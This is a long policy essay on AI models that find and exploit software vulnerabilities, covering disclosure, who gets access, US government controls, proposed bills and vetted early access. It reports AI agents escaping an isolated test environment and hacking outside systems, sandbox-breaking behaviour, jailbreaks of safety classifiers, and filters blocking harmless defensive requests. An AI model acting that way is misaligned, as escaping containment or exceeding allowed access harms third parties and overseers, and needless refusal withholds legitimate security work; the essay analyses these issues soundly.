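# Advanced AI for finding software vulnerabilities as a national strategic asset: who holds it, who controls access, and what follows

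## Software vulnerabilities, the AI that finds them, and three kinds of concentration

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do things its owner does not allow, such as crashing a server, reading another person's files or taking over a machine. Every large program has some, and until recently only a few specialists could find the serious ones. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds such flaws and builds working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic let only selected organisations use it. Other developers soon had strong models of their own, the US government intervened over who could have them, and people in countries that build no such models began to ask what would happen if they lost access. Since then, people have argued about who should hold this capability and who should decide on access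 to it.

### The life of a vulnerability

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small flaw in FFmpeg, a free library that nearly every big video service uses to decode files. For the common H.264 format, FFmpeg cuts each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. It marks blocks that have no slice with the filler number 65,535. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no real slice gets near that number, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices. One slice then has the same number as the filler, so the decoder treats a block that does not exist as a neighbour in the same slice, writes data outside its own memory and crashes. Mythos Preview found the flaw after human reviewers and automated tests had missed it for sixteen years. A flaw like this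 is called a vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of one, and Anthropic's researchers doubted that anyone could use this flaw to do much more than crash the program.

Once someone finds a flaw, a fairly settled procedure follows. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, published by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers deal with each other, lists six phases. The first is discovery. The finder then reports the flaw to the maker, or to a go-between if needed. The maker checks that the report is right and ranks it against the others in the queue, then writes and tests a remedy, usually a patch. The parties publish an advisory. Finally, the people who run the software install the fix, and their machines remain vulnerable until they do.

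A published flaw normally gets a numbered CVE entry in the public register of known flaws. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe a voluntary international scheme in which authorised organisations, including software makers such as Microsoft and Oracle, assign the numbers and publish the records. According to NIST, the US standards agency, these organisations can reserve numbers, so a number may exist before the public learns which flaw it refers to. An entry only identifies a flaw, and the role of assigning numbers does not include helping anyone patch.

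An attacker has two opportunities to exploit a flaw. One comes before any fix exists, if he finds the flaw himself. Such a flaw is called a zero-day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's count of zero-days includes only flaws that somebody exploited maliciously before a patch was public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research in which such flaws stayed open for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, after the attack was noticed.

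The fix itself creates the other opening for attackers, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) points out that a device that skips the update stays exposed to everyone who has looked. Working backwards from a patch used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did it alone, starting from a CVE number and the identifier of a code change.

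Meanwhile, organisations are taking longer to install patches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises a yearly study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. Organisations in the study took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier, and they fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be under attack. Those figures end in October 2025, so AI-driven discovery cannot explain them. Attackers are also getting faster. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), from the French news site Clubic, cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. In one case, attackers tried to exploit flaws in a supermarket refrigerator controller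 an hour and forty minutes after the flaws appeared in the US database. The controller's maker had stopped issuing fixes.

Different people also keep finding the same flaw. The team behind OpenSSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote servers, has seen several cases where one researcher's AI tools found a bug and another researcher then found it independently, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The team now releases fixes more often instead of batching them. *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026), from the newsletter AI Central, describes a similar case in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites. One firm found two critical flaws in August 2026 with an OpenAI model, and another found them days later with a Google model. The longer a software maker leaves a flaw unfixed or a government keeps one secret, the more likely it is that someone else has found it too.

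### One skill, two uses

Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked Mythos Preview, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might break, ran the program to test the guess, and returned a report with a demonstration attack. A fresh copy of the model then judged whether the report was valid and worth pursuing. A criminal would want to do all of this except report the flaw to the software's maker. The demonstration convinces the maker that the flaw is real, but it is also the first piece of an attack.

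In March 2026 Anthropic described its model Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A month later it had a model, Mythos Preview, that did both well. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody trained Mythos Preview for this; the ability came from its getting better at coding and at working alone. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to join small exploits into a complete attack, and that this was a main reason for the restricted release. A developer can still try to offer only the ability to find vulnerabilities by adding filters that block the most dangerous requests, but the underlying model can still exploit them.

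Anthropic expects defenders to win in the long run, and cites the history of fuzzers, tools that throw millions of random inputs at a program and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a routine part of keeping shared software safe. The precedent is relevant but imperfect, because a fuzzer leaves a human to work out what to do with a crash, whereas Mythos Preview often does that part as well. Anthropic also concedes that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly. Some attackers have already started using AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that the company believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks that its discovery of the exploit may have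 prevented this.

### From scarce experts to cheap search

Most flaws stayed hidden because of the cost of the search, which Mosk describes as slow, expensive and skilled human work. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with at least one published flaw in 2024, across all the world's software. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* that anyone who looked hard enough at modern software would find critical flaws, but only the best hackers could look that hard and their time was limited. A flaw that let a stranger crash machines over the network sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Mythos Preview found it during a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings.

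AI had been getting better at hacking for some time. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models for these skills since 2023. In late 2024 Google reported that its agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, before the faulty code reached an official release. In May 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. That September Anthropic caught a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using Anthropic's coding agent for espionage against roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the agent's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 per cent, though it used familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

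By early 2026, publicly available models were already finding many serious flaws. Opus 4.6 produced 112 bug reports for the Firefox browser, all of them genuine, and IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing aims to reshape IT cybersecurity* mentions an Anthropic researcher who used AI to find a Linux flaw dating from 2003. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, was still a jump, and Anthropic is not the only source for this. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls it a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving fast.

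The bottleneck then shifted from finding flaws to fixing them. When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had fully patched fewer than one per cent of the flaws it had found. VulnCheck's count of CVEs for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, and *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports a suspicion that hurried patches were breaking things.

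Most of this increase came from sources other than the restricted model. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck attributes just 442 of the year's entries, about half a per cent, to Anthropic. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks most of the rest come from many researchers and firms using AI tools. That is more a judgement than a count, since VulnCheck could find only 1,061 flaws in the first half of the year whose credits mention AI, but it is hard to think of another reason for the number to double. The credits also leave out flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own products. Still, searching well does not seem to require the very best model. According to AI Central, a start-up called depthfirst ran its own agent over FFmpeg in June and reported 21 unknown flaws for about $1,000. Anthropic had spent roughly ten times that on the same code.

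### Builders, users and off switches

People who say this capability is too concentrated may mean different things. Often they mean that few firms can build the models. Woodward and Rogoyski place the producers in the United States and China, which together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Ball guessed in April that one American company had the capability, that two or three would have it within about six weeks, and that America's adversaries would have it within a year or two. If he is right, this kind of concentration will decrease over time without intervention.

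Concentration can also mean that few organisations may use the models. This need not depend on the number of developers, since even a sole developer could sell to everybody. Anthropic began with about 50 partners and, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), added around 150 in June. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access. Independent researchers who sell flaws to software makers for a bounty had no access at the start, and firms under Chinese or Russian control have been ineligible throughout. Mosk notes that this exclusion comes from the company's terms, not from a law, although it follows the same borders that an export control would. Safety may not be the only reason for limiting access. Ball reckoned that Mythos cost about five times as much to run as Anthropic's previous best model and that the company lacked the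 computing power to serve it to the public. If so, more data centres would lift part of the restriction, whatever anyone decides about risk.

The remaining worry is that only a few states have the power to cut off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department demanded licences before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. More competition between American firms would not have helped those users, because the same government has power over all of those firms, and neither would a longer list of approved customers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, among other things, negotiating guarantees of access and keeping open-weight models in reserve. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these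 models, which include Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and nobody can recall a file that is already on a country's own servers. However, they perform worse on cyber tasks, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider this reserve more exposed to politics than most people assume.

### Something to guard, or something to supply

The word "strategic" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A strategic asset usually means something too important to national rivalry for a government to leave entirely to private choices. Much of its value comes from rivals not having it, so every leak is a loss and it is better to have few users. An electricity grid is strategic in a different sense, because many people depend on it and the harm comes when somebody goes without. Banks, hospitals and armies run much of the same software, so a flaw in that shared code seems more like a problem with the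 grid than a stolen weapon.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, but also suggests that an independent body joining companies and governments might eventually take over the project's security work. These aims can be compatible if a country restricts access to the model, Mythos, and shares the fixes. This works rather well for open-source code, since a fix to the Linux kernel is free to users in China and the United States alike. It works badly for private code owned by firms without access to the model. Nobody uses Mythos to check a Chinese firm's code on that firm's behalf, so the firm's customers, wherever they live, don't get the extra fixes.

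A state may also want to keep the flaws themselves secret. A zero-day is useful to a spy agency that alone knows about it, but reporting it to the software's maker ends that usefulness. As AI makes flaws easier to find, keeping one secret becomes less worthwhile, because someone with a rival model may soon find it too.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement over policy comes down to four questions of fact. The first is how long the leading models will stay ahead. If rivals and open-weight models catch up within months, restricting access gives defenders little more than a head start on patching, while a lead of several years would give its holder real power over everyone else. The second is whether selective access makes software safer. The case for it assumes that the chosen firms find flaws before attackers do, and that the fixes reach people who weren't given access. The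 third is whether export controls would keep the capability at home or push foreign users towards Chinese open-weight models and leave allies worse defended. The fourth is whether governments get flaws fixed. A state that controlled the strongest models would often learn of a flaw before the software's maker did, and would have to choose between reporting it and keeping it for its own use.

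## The case for government control

An asset can be important to a country without needing much attention from its government. Ding and Dafoe's *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), which distinguishes strategic assets from merely important ones, gives the example of machine guns. Every army needs them, but most states can make or buy them easily, so national leaders don't have to think about them. People who think the state should guard and direct AI that finds software flaws need a similar distinction, because it is much harder to show that a government should control this capability than to show that it is important.

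Ding and Dafoe argue that an asset is strategic when it comes with "important rivalrous externalities". An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker, so firms and individual military branches tend to neglect it. It is rivalrous if one country gets it and its competitors don't. As a formula, strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization, where nationalization measures how far the externality stays within one nation. Because the terms multiply, an asset that scores near zero on any one of them is not strategic. Published basic science, for example, fails on nationalization because rivals can read it too.

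AI that finds vulnerabilities scores well on the first two terms. A software maker that skips an expensive search saves money while its customers suffer the break-ins, and a bank that pays to find a flaw in a shared library protects every other bank that uses it. Without intervention, companies will search less than they would if they bore all the consequences. The score on nationalization, the degree to which the benefits stay within one country, depends on how people use the model. It is low when they repair shared software such as the Linux kernel, because the fixes also help rivals. It is high when they attack with an exploit that one government keeps to itself, or defend a network that only one country runs. The case for guarding the model therefore rests mostly on its use in attacks. Repair work might justify public money, but it gives a government little reason to stop others from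 using the model.

### Three reasons for a state to step in

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics. The cumulative logic covers assets with high barriers to entry, where experience and scale keep the leader ahead. Their standard example is aircraft engines, where China's defence firms still lag behind the top producers despite state support. This logic seems to fit frontier models only partly. Training them takes huge amounts of computing power and accumulated know-how, but the cumulative logic calls for state help because private investors won't put in enough, and investors have readily funded AI companies. The lead may not last either. Ding and Dafoe expected large first-mover advantages to be hard to keep in military uses of AI that build directly on open civilian research, and easier to keep in complex weapons. Searching code for flaws seems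 closer to the first. A start-up's own agent had already searched FFmpeg's code cheaply, and in June 2026 more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They had an interest in saying so, since they wanted the government to restore access, but many of them also said they regularly used other models for the same work.

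The infrastructure logic covers assets whose benefits spread across a whole economy or military, such as railways and electricity. Ding and Dafoe think this logic matters most for AI in general, and it also fits vulnerability detection best. They use radar as a cautionary example. The German navy began working on it in the early 1930s but didn't tell the air force. When British bombers raided Germany two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters went up. A model that finds flaws is similarly wasted if the findings never reach the hospital or water company running the flawed code, and a government is well placed to make sure they do. But this logic favors spreading the capability. A state that follows it should want many more defenders to have good tools, which is hard to reconcile with guarding a model closely.

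The dependency logic covers essential goods with few suppliers and few substitutes. In the First World War, Britain's blockade cut Germany off from Chile, which produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, an ingredient of explosives. The logic applies closely to countries that rent access to American models. It applies less well to the United States, because the suppliers are American, but Ding and Dafoe add that relying on a single domestic supplier can also be dangerous. In 1988 Avtex, the only maker of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. Certifying another source would have taken longer than the stockpile would have lasted, so the government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open. In April 2026 Washington depended on Anthropic in a comparable way. That dependence has weakened as other developers have caught up,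 but an agency using a closed model still needs the developer to keep providing it, whereas it buys a warhead only once.

The theory supports a mixed role for the state, which should keep the technology's offensive uses away from adversaries, spread its defensive uses widely, and avoid relying on one company. Ding and Dafoe also warn against going straight from calling an asset strategic to adopting a policy for it, because governments waste money, choose badly and give in to lobbying, and can do more damage than the problem they set out to fix.

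### What Warner said the NSA told him

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying and code-breaking service, and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that voluntary testing of such models is not enough.

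Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) supports part of this account. It cites an unnamed US official who said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that the model identified flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official cautioned that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The claims "broke into" and "almost all" still rest on Warner's second-hand account.

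The story then spread online as a false claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces Warner's remark to an internal exercise in which the agency's own testers reportedly used Mythos to probe its networks. Shashank Joshi, whose Economist article had spread the quotation, said it would be a mistake to read it literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". Nobody has said publicly what those conditions were. It matters a lot whether the testers started inside the classified networks or had to get in from outside.

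Even the cautious version is alarming, since the owners of these systems already had every reason to look for flaws. But it doesn't show how much better Mythos is than other models. If the letter-writers are right that other models are about as good, America's classified networks are in more danger than Warner suggested, and controlling one company's model does less to protect them.

A more basic argument concerns sovereignty. Dean Ball, quoted in Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, wrote that a model like Mythos "implicates the sovereignty of the state itself". His view is understandable, because for a time a private company decided which organisations could have a tool that found holes in the systems protecting government secrets, and voters had no say.

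Two accidents in July strengthened the argument for supervising the companies too, because a government that only checked models before release would have caught neither. During a test, an OpenAI agent running partly on an unreleased prototype escaped its isolated environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after what it called a misunderstanding with a testing partner left them connected to the internet. The *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) covers both incidents.

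### The order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 in response to Mythos, makes government review voluntary, though accounts have disagreed on this point. The director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under a separate clause, none of this authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

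The confusion predates the draft, which came out in May. Some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The FDA must approve medicines before anyone can sell them, but the draft already ruled out a similar requirement for AI. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that the draft had asked for access up to 90 days before release, three times the period in the final version.

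Still, a developer that had watched the events of June would think hard before turning down a voluntary review. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export law to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. On 26 June OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. The order itself compelled neither company. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call it "formally voluntary" and say it went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry, which seems right.

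The order's other main product is a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which closely follows the infrastructure logic. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, and the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Pentagon run it with industry. It is meant to stop organisations scanning the same code twice, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which fixes to prioritise. By August it was screening reports and removing duplicates for CISA's existing disclosure platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

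That is useful, because maintainers now receive far more reports than they can handle. But Gold Eagle cannot make anyone fix a vulnerability. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) also noted at the launch that the administration had not named the agency in charge of daily operations or explained how it would protect the data, which would amount to a list of unpatched vulnerabilities in American infrastructure. Companies had another reason to hesitate, because the main legal protections for firms that share such information ran only to 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected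 some help with deciding what to patch first.

### Bills that would make it compulsory

Supporters of stronger control want Congress to replace this arrangement with law. As of early December 2026 several proposals exist and none has passed.

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July, relies mostly on inspection. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess developers. Developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The original bill would also have stopped states from adding certain rules of their own,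 which critics attacked most. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that keeps stronger state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that there was still no formal bill text a week later.

Two other proposals would give officials more direct control. The newsletter Transformer described both in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, more than twice the time that has passed since Anthropic announced Mythos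 Preview. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside the companies but wanted a law requiring every company to accept them.

The bill that deals most directly with hacking ability, the American AI Security Act, has had less attention. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them. Reviewers would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

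The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a released AI system after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The Hugging Face break-in prompted the bill, which its sponsors introduced two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Yet the bill might not have applied to that break-in. Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing, while the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

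Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants this kind of government power over his own industry. He replied to the June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asked for outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training, while opposing a general pause. Blocking training goes further than refusing release, but it makes sense after July because a model can now do damage before anyone outside the company has it. Amodei's support weakens the claim that officials would have to impose control on an unwilling industry, though it doesn't prove the policy right, since a large company can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small rival.

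The politics remain difficult. Trump prefers what the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) calls "self-policing", and in September he signed an accord with leading AI and chip executives that consists largely of voluntary measures such as safety audits. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). To override a veto, they would still need around thirty House Republicans and eleven Republican senators.

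### Control used to punish

The main objection to government control is that a government can use it to punish AI companies it dislikes, and critics say the Trump administration already has. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", American procurement law's term for the danger that an adversary might sabotage or spy through a supplier. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) describes the blacklisting as retaliation. Warner had said in late February, as reports of the defence secretary's demands emerged, that the department was trying to "bully" a leading American company.

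The critics have the stronger argument in this dispute, because refusing to sell on the Pentagon's terms is a strange reason to treat an American firm as a channel for foreign sabotage. Their case against the June restriction on Anthropic's models has less evidence behind it. A person familiar with the administration's thinking complained to Axios about "ideological differences" with the company. But officials also cited a security finding that the models' safety restrictions could be bypassed, and they lifted the order after eighteen days. The order may have had more than one motive.

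The dispute also seems to have hurt the security that government control is supposed to protect. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA lost access to Mythos during the dispute. If that is right, the agency best placed to use the model against America's adversaries went without it because its own government was fighting with the supplier. The shortage resembles the Avtex case, except that this time the government helped cause it.

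Supporters of control reply that the problem is power used without set rules, and that Congress can fix it by writing those rules into law. Warner and four other Democratic senators made this argument on 4 August, in a letter published with the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They asked for a law with public standards and, in the meantime, for an explanation of how a company would get notice of a restriction, present technical evidence, and appeal. They also asked how officials would treat developers with comparable models consistently, which is probably the best single test for political motives. The June order offers none of this. Its benchmark is classified, and under its final provisions it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

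The reply is good but has gaps. Both contested actions used powers that Congress had already granted, one over military purchasing and the other over exports. A new law with careful standards would do little if an angry administration could still use the old powers, so Congress would have to narrow those too. The purchasing power would be harder to narrow, because the Pentagon has to be able to turn down suppliers, and a law about the safety of AI models would probably leave that discretion alone.

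Courts are also slow. A legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued over the June restriction, but the Commerce Department lifted it within the month, after customers around the world had already lost the models. A later ruling that the order was unlawful could not have restored the access they lost in those weeks. The deadline in the American AI Security Act protects developers better in one respect, because delay by officials would work in the developer's favour. It would not help a company facing a sudden order about a model already on sale.

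Who does the reviewing also matters. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He has a point, especially about tests against classified systems. But the NSA, which would do the reviewing under his bill, is part of the Defense Department, which blacklisted Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would have licensed outsiders do much of the assessment but leave the power to suspend with the commerce secretary, whose department issued the June restriction. Either way, a political appointee would make the final decision under a standard as loose as "imminent catastrophic risk".

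The rest of the reply is still fairly strong, because AI companies would be subject to government control even if these bills were rejected. The administration showed in June that existing law lets it cut off everyone's access to a model within hours. A statute that required published reasons, equal treatment of comparable models and a quick hearing would make that power harder to abuse, even if the Pentagon could still retaliate against a company over a contract.

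## The case for giving vetted defenders access first

No law settled who should get the strongest models first, so Anthropic and OpenAI decided themselves. Both gave early access to software defenders whose identities they checked, and promised to admit more later. AI policy researchers call this differential access, which means giving defenders a capability sooner, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else.

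### Why defenders should go first

Attackers and defenders search the same code for the same flaws. Mosk points out that finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. The timing of a defender's access to a better tool therefore matters a lot. A defender who gets the tool some months before attackers can remove flaws they would have found, whereas if both get it on the same day, they race for each flaw.

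In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. If Anthropic withheld Mythos from everyone, defenders would lose that time to fix flaws. If it sold Mythos to everyone, criminals could use it before existing flaws were fixed. A fairly small number of organisations maintain the software that most others run, so a few hundred of them with early access could fix flaws for billions of users. Anthropic could then widen access, because attackers with a similar model would find fewer flaws to exploit.

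The case for early access depends on defenders finding and fixing flaws before attackers get a similar model. By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source projects that it rated high or critical, according to Anthropic. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

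The number of recorded fixes was low partly because the usual 90 days for making a fix had not run out and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also called the low number a genuine problem, because open-source maintainers were already overloaded. Firms that fix their own code go faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker public model. So a head start probably helps Apple or Microsoft more than a volunteer project whose code is widely shared.

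The head start does some good even if defenders don't finish, since every flaw they fix early is one fewer for attackers. But if most of the work remains when rival models arrive, the policy will have kept the tool from many defenders in return for a partial gain. The early end of Anthropic's forecast for those models was the start of December 2026.

### Who got Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic named twelve launch partners for Project Glasswing, including itself. The others were three big cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three sellers of network or security products (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), Apple, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them.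 Members could search their own code and open-source code, and test the defences of their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. The Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million, and the rest went through the Linux Foundation to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF.

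All twelve are headquartered in the United States. IBM, another American firm, announced on 19 May that it had joined. The expansion on 2 June added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name the new members, but SecurityWeek found that several had announced their own membership, including Dragos, Tenable, BT and Hitachi. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

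The programme then had about 200 members. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so the programme covered at most about 0.1 per cent of them. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), said that a capability held by 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He sells security products, so he has an interest in wider release. His point applies less to makers of operating systems, whose fixes reach all their users, than to a hospital or factory running software that nobody in the programme maintains.

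The bar on Chinese and Russian firms is older than Mythos and covers every model Anthropic sells, since the company does not offer its services in either country. Mosk reports that in September 2025 Anthropic extended the restriction to companies majority-owned by entities in such places, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Germany therefore can't buy even the weakest Claude model. The rule makes sense if the worry is that a government might force a firm to hand over its access, but it applies no matter how many people use the firm's software. Huawei and Lenovo got no access, though they would probably pass the test of 100 million people affected.

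### How the developers widened access

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards "robust enough". Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has filters, called classifiers, that look for dangerous requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. Testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards in general. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department issued its order, and officials cited a way around the restrictions as a reason. Adding a filter is easier than adding a patch, but widening access this way relies on nobody getting past the filter.

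The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit writing. In early testing it blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the new safeguards are just as robust, as Anthropic says, more than half of what Fable 5.1 blocked was probably harmless. That gives some idea of how much legitimate work filters block for defenders without special access.

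Anthropic has also started to offer the model's results without direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when a user can steer the model directly, and much less likely when the user receives only a patch or a security alert. Customers on its Enterprise plan can therefore use Claude Security to have Mythos scan code they own, without joining a vetting scheme. They get a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix. This is probably the company's best idea for reaching more defenders. Its weakness is that a customer could in principle copy someone else's open-source library and scan it as if it were its own. A list of flaws in that library would be useful to an attacker even without exploits.

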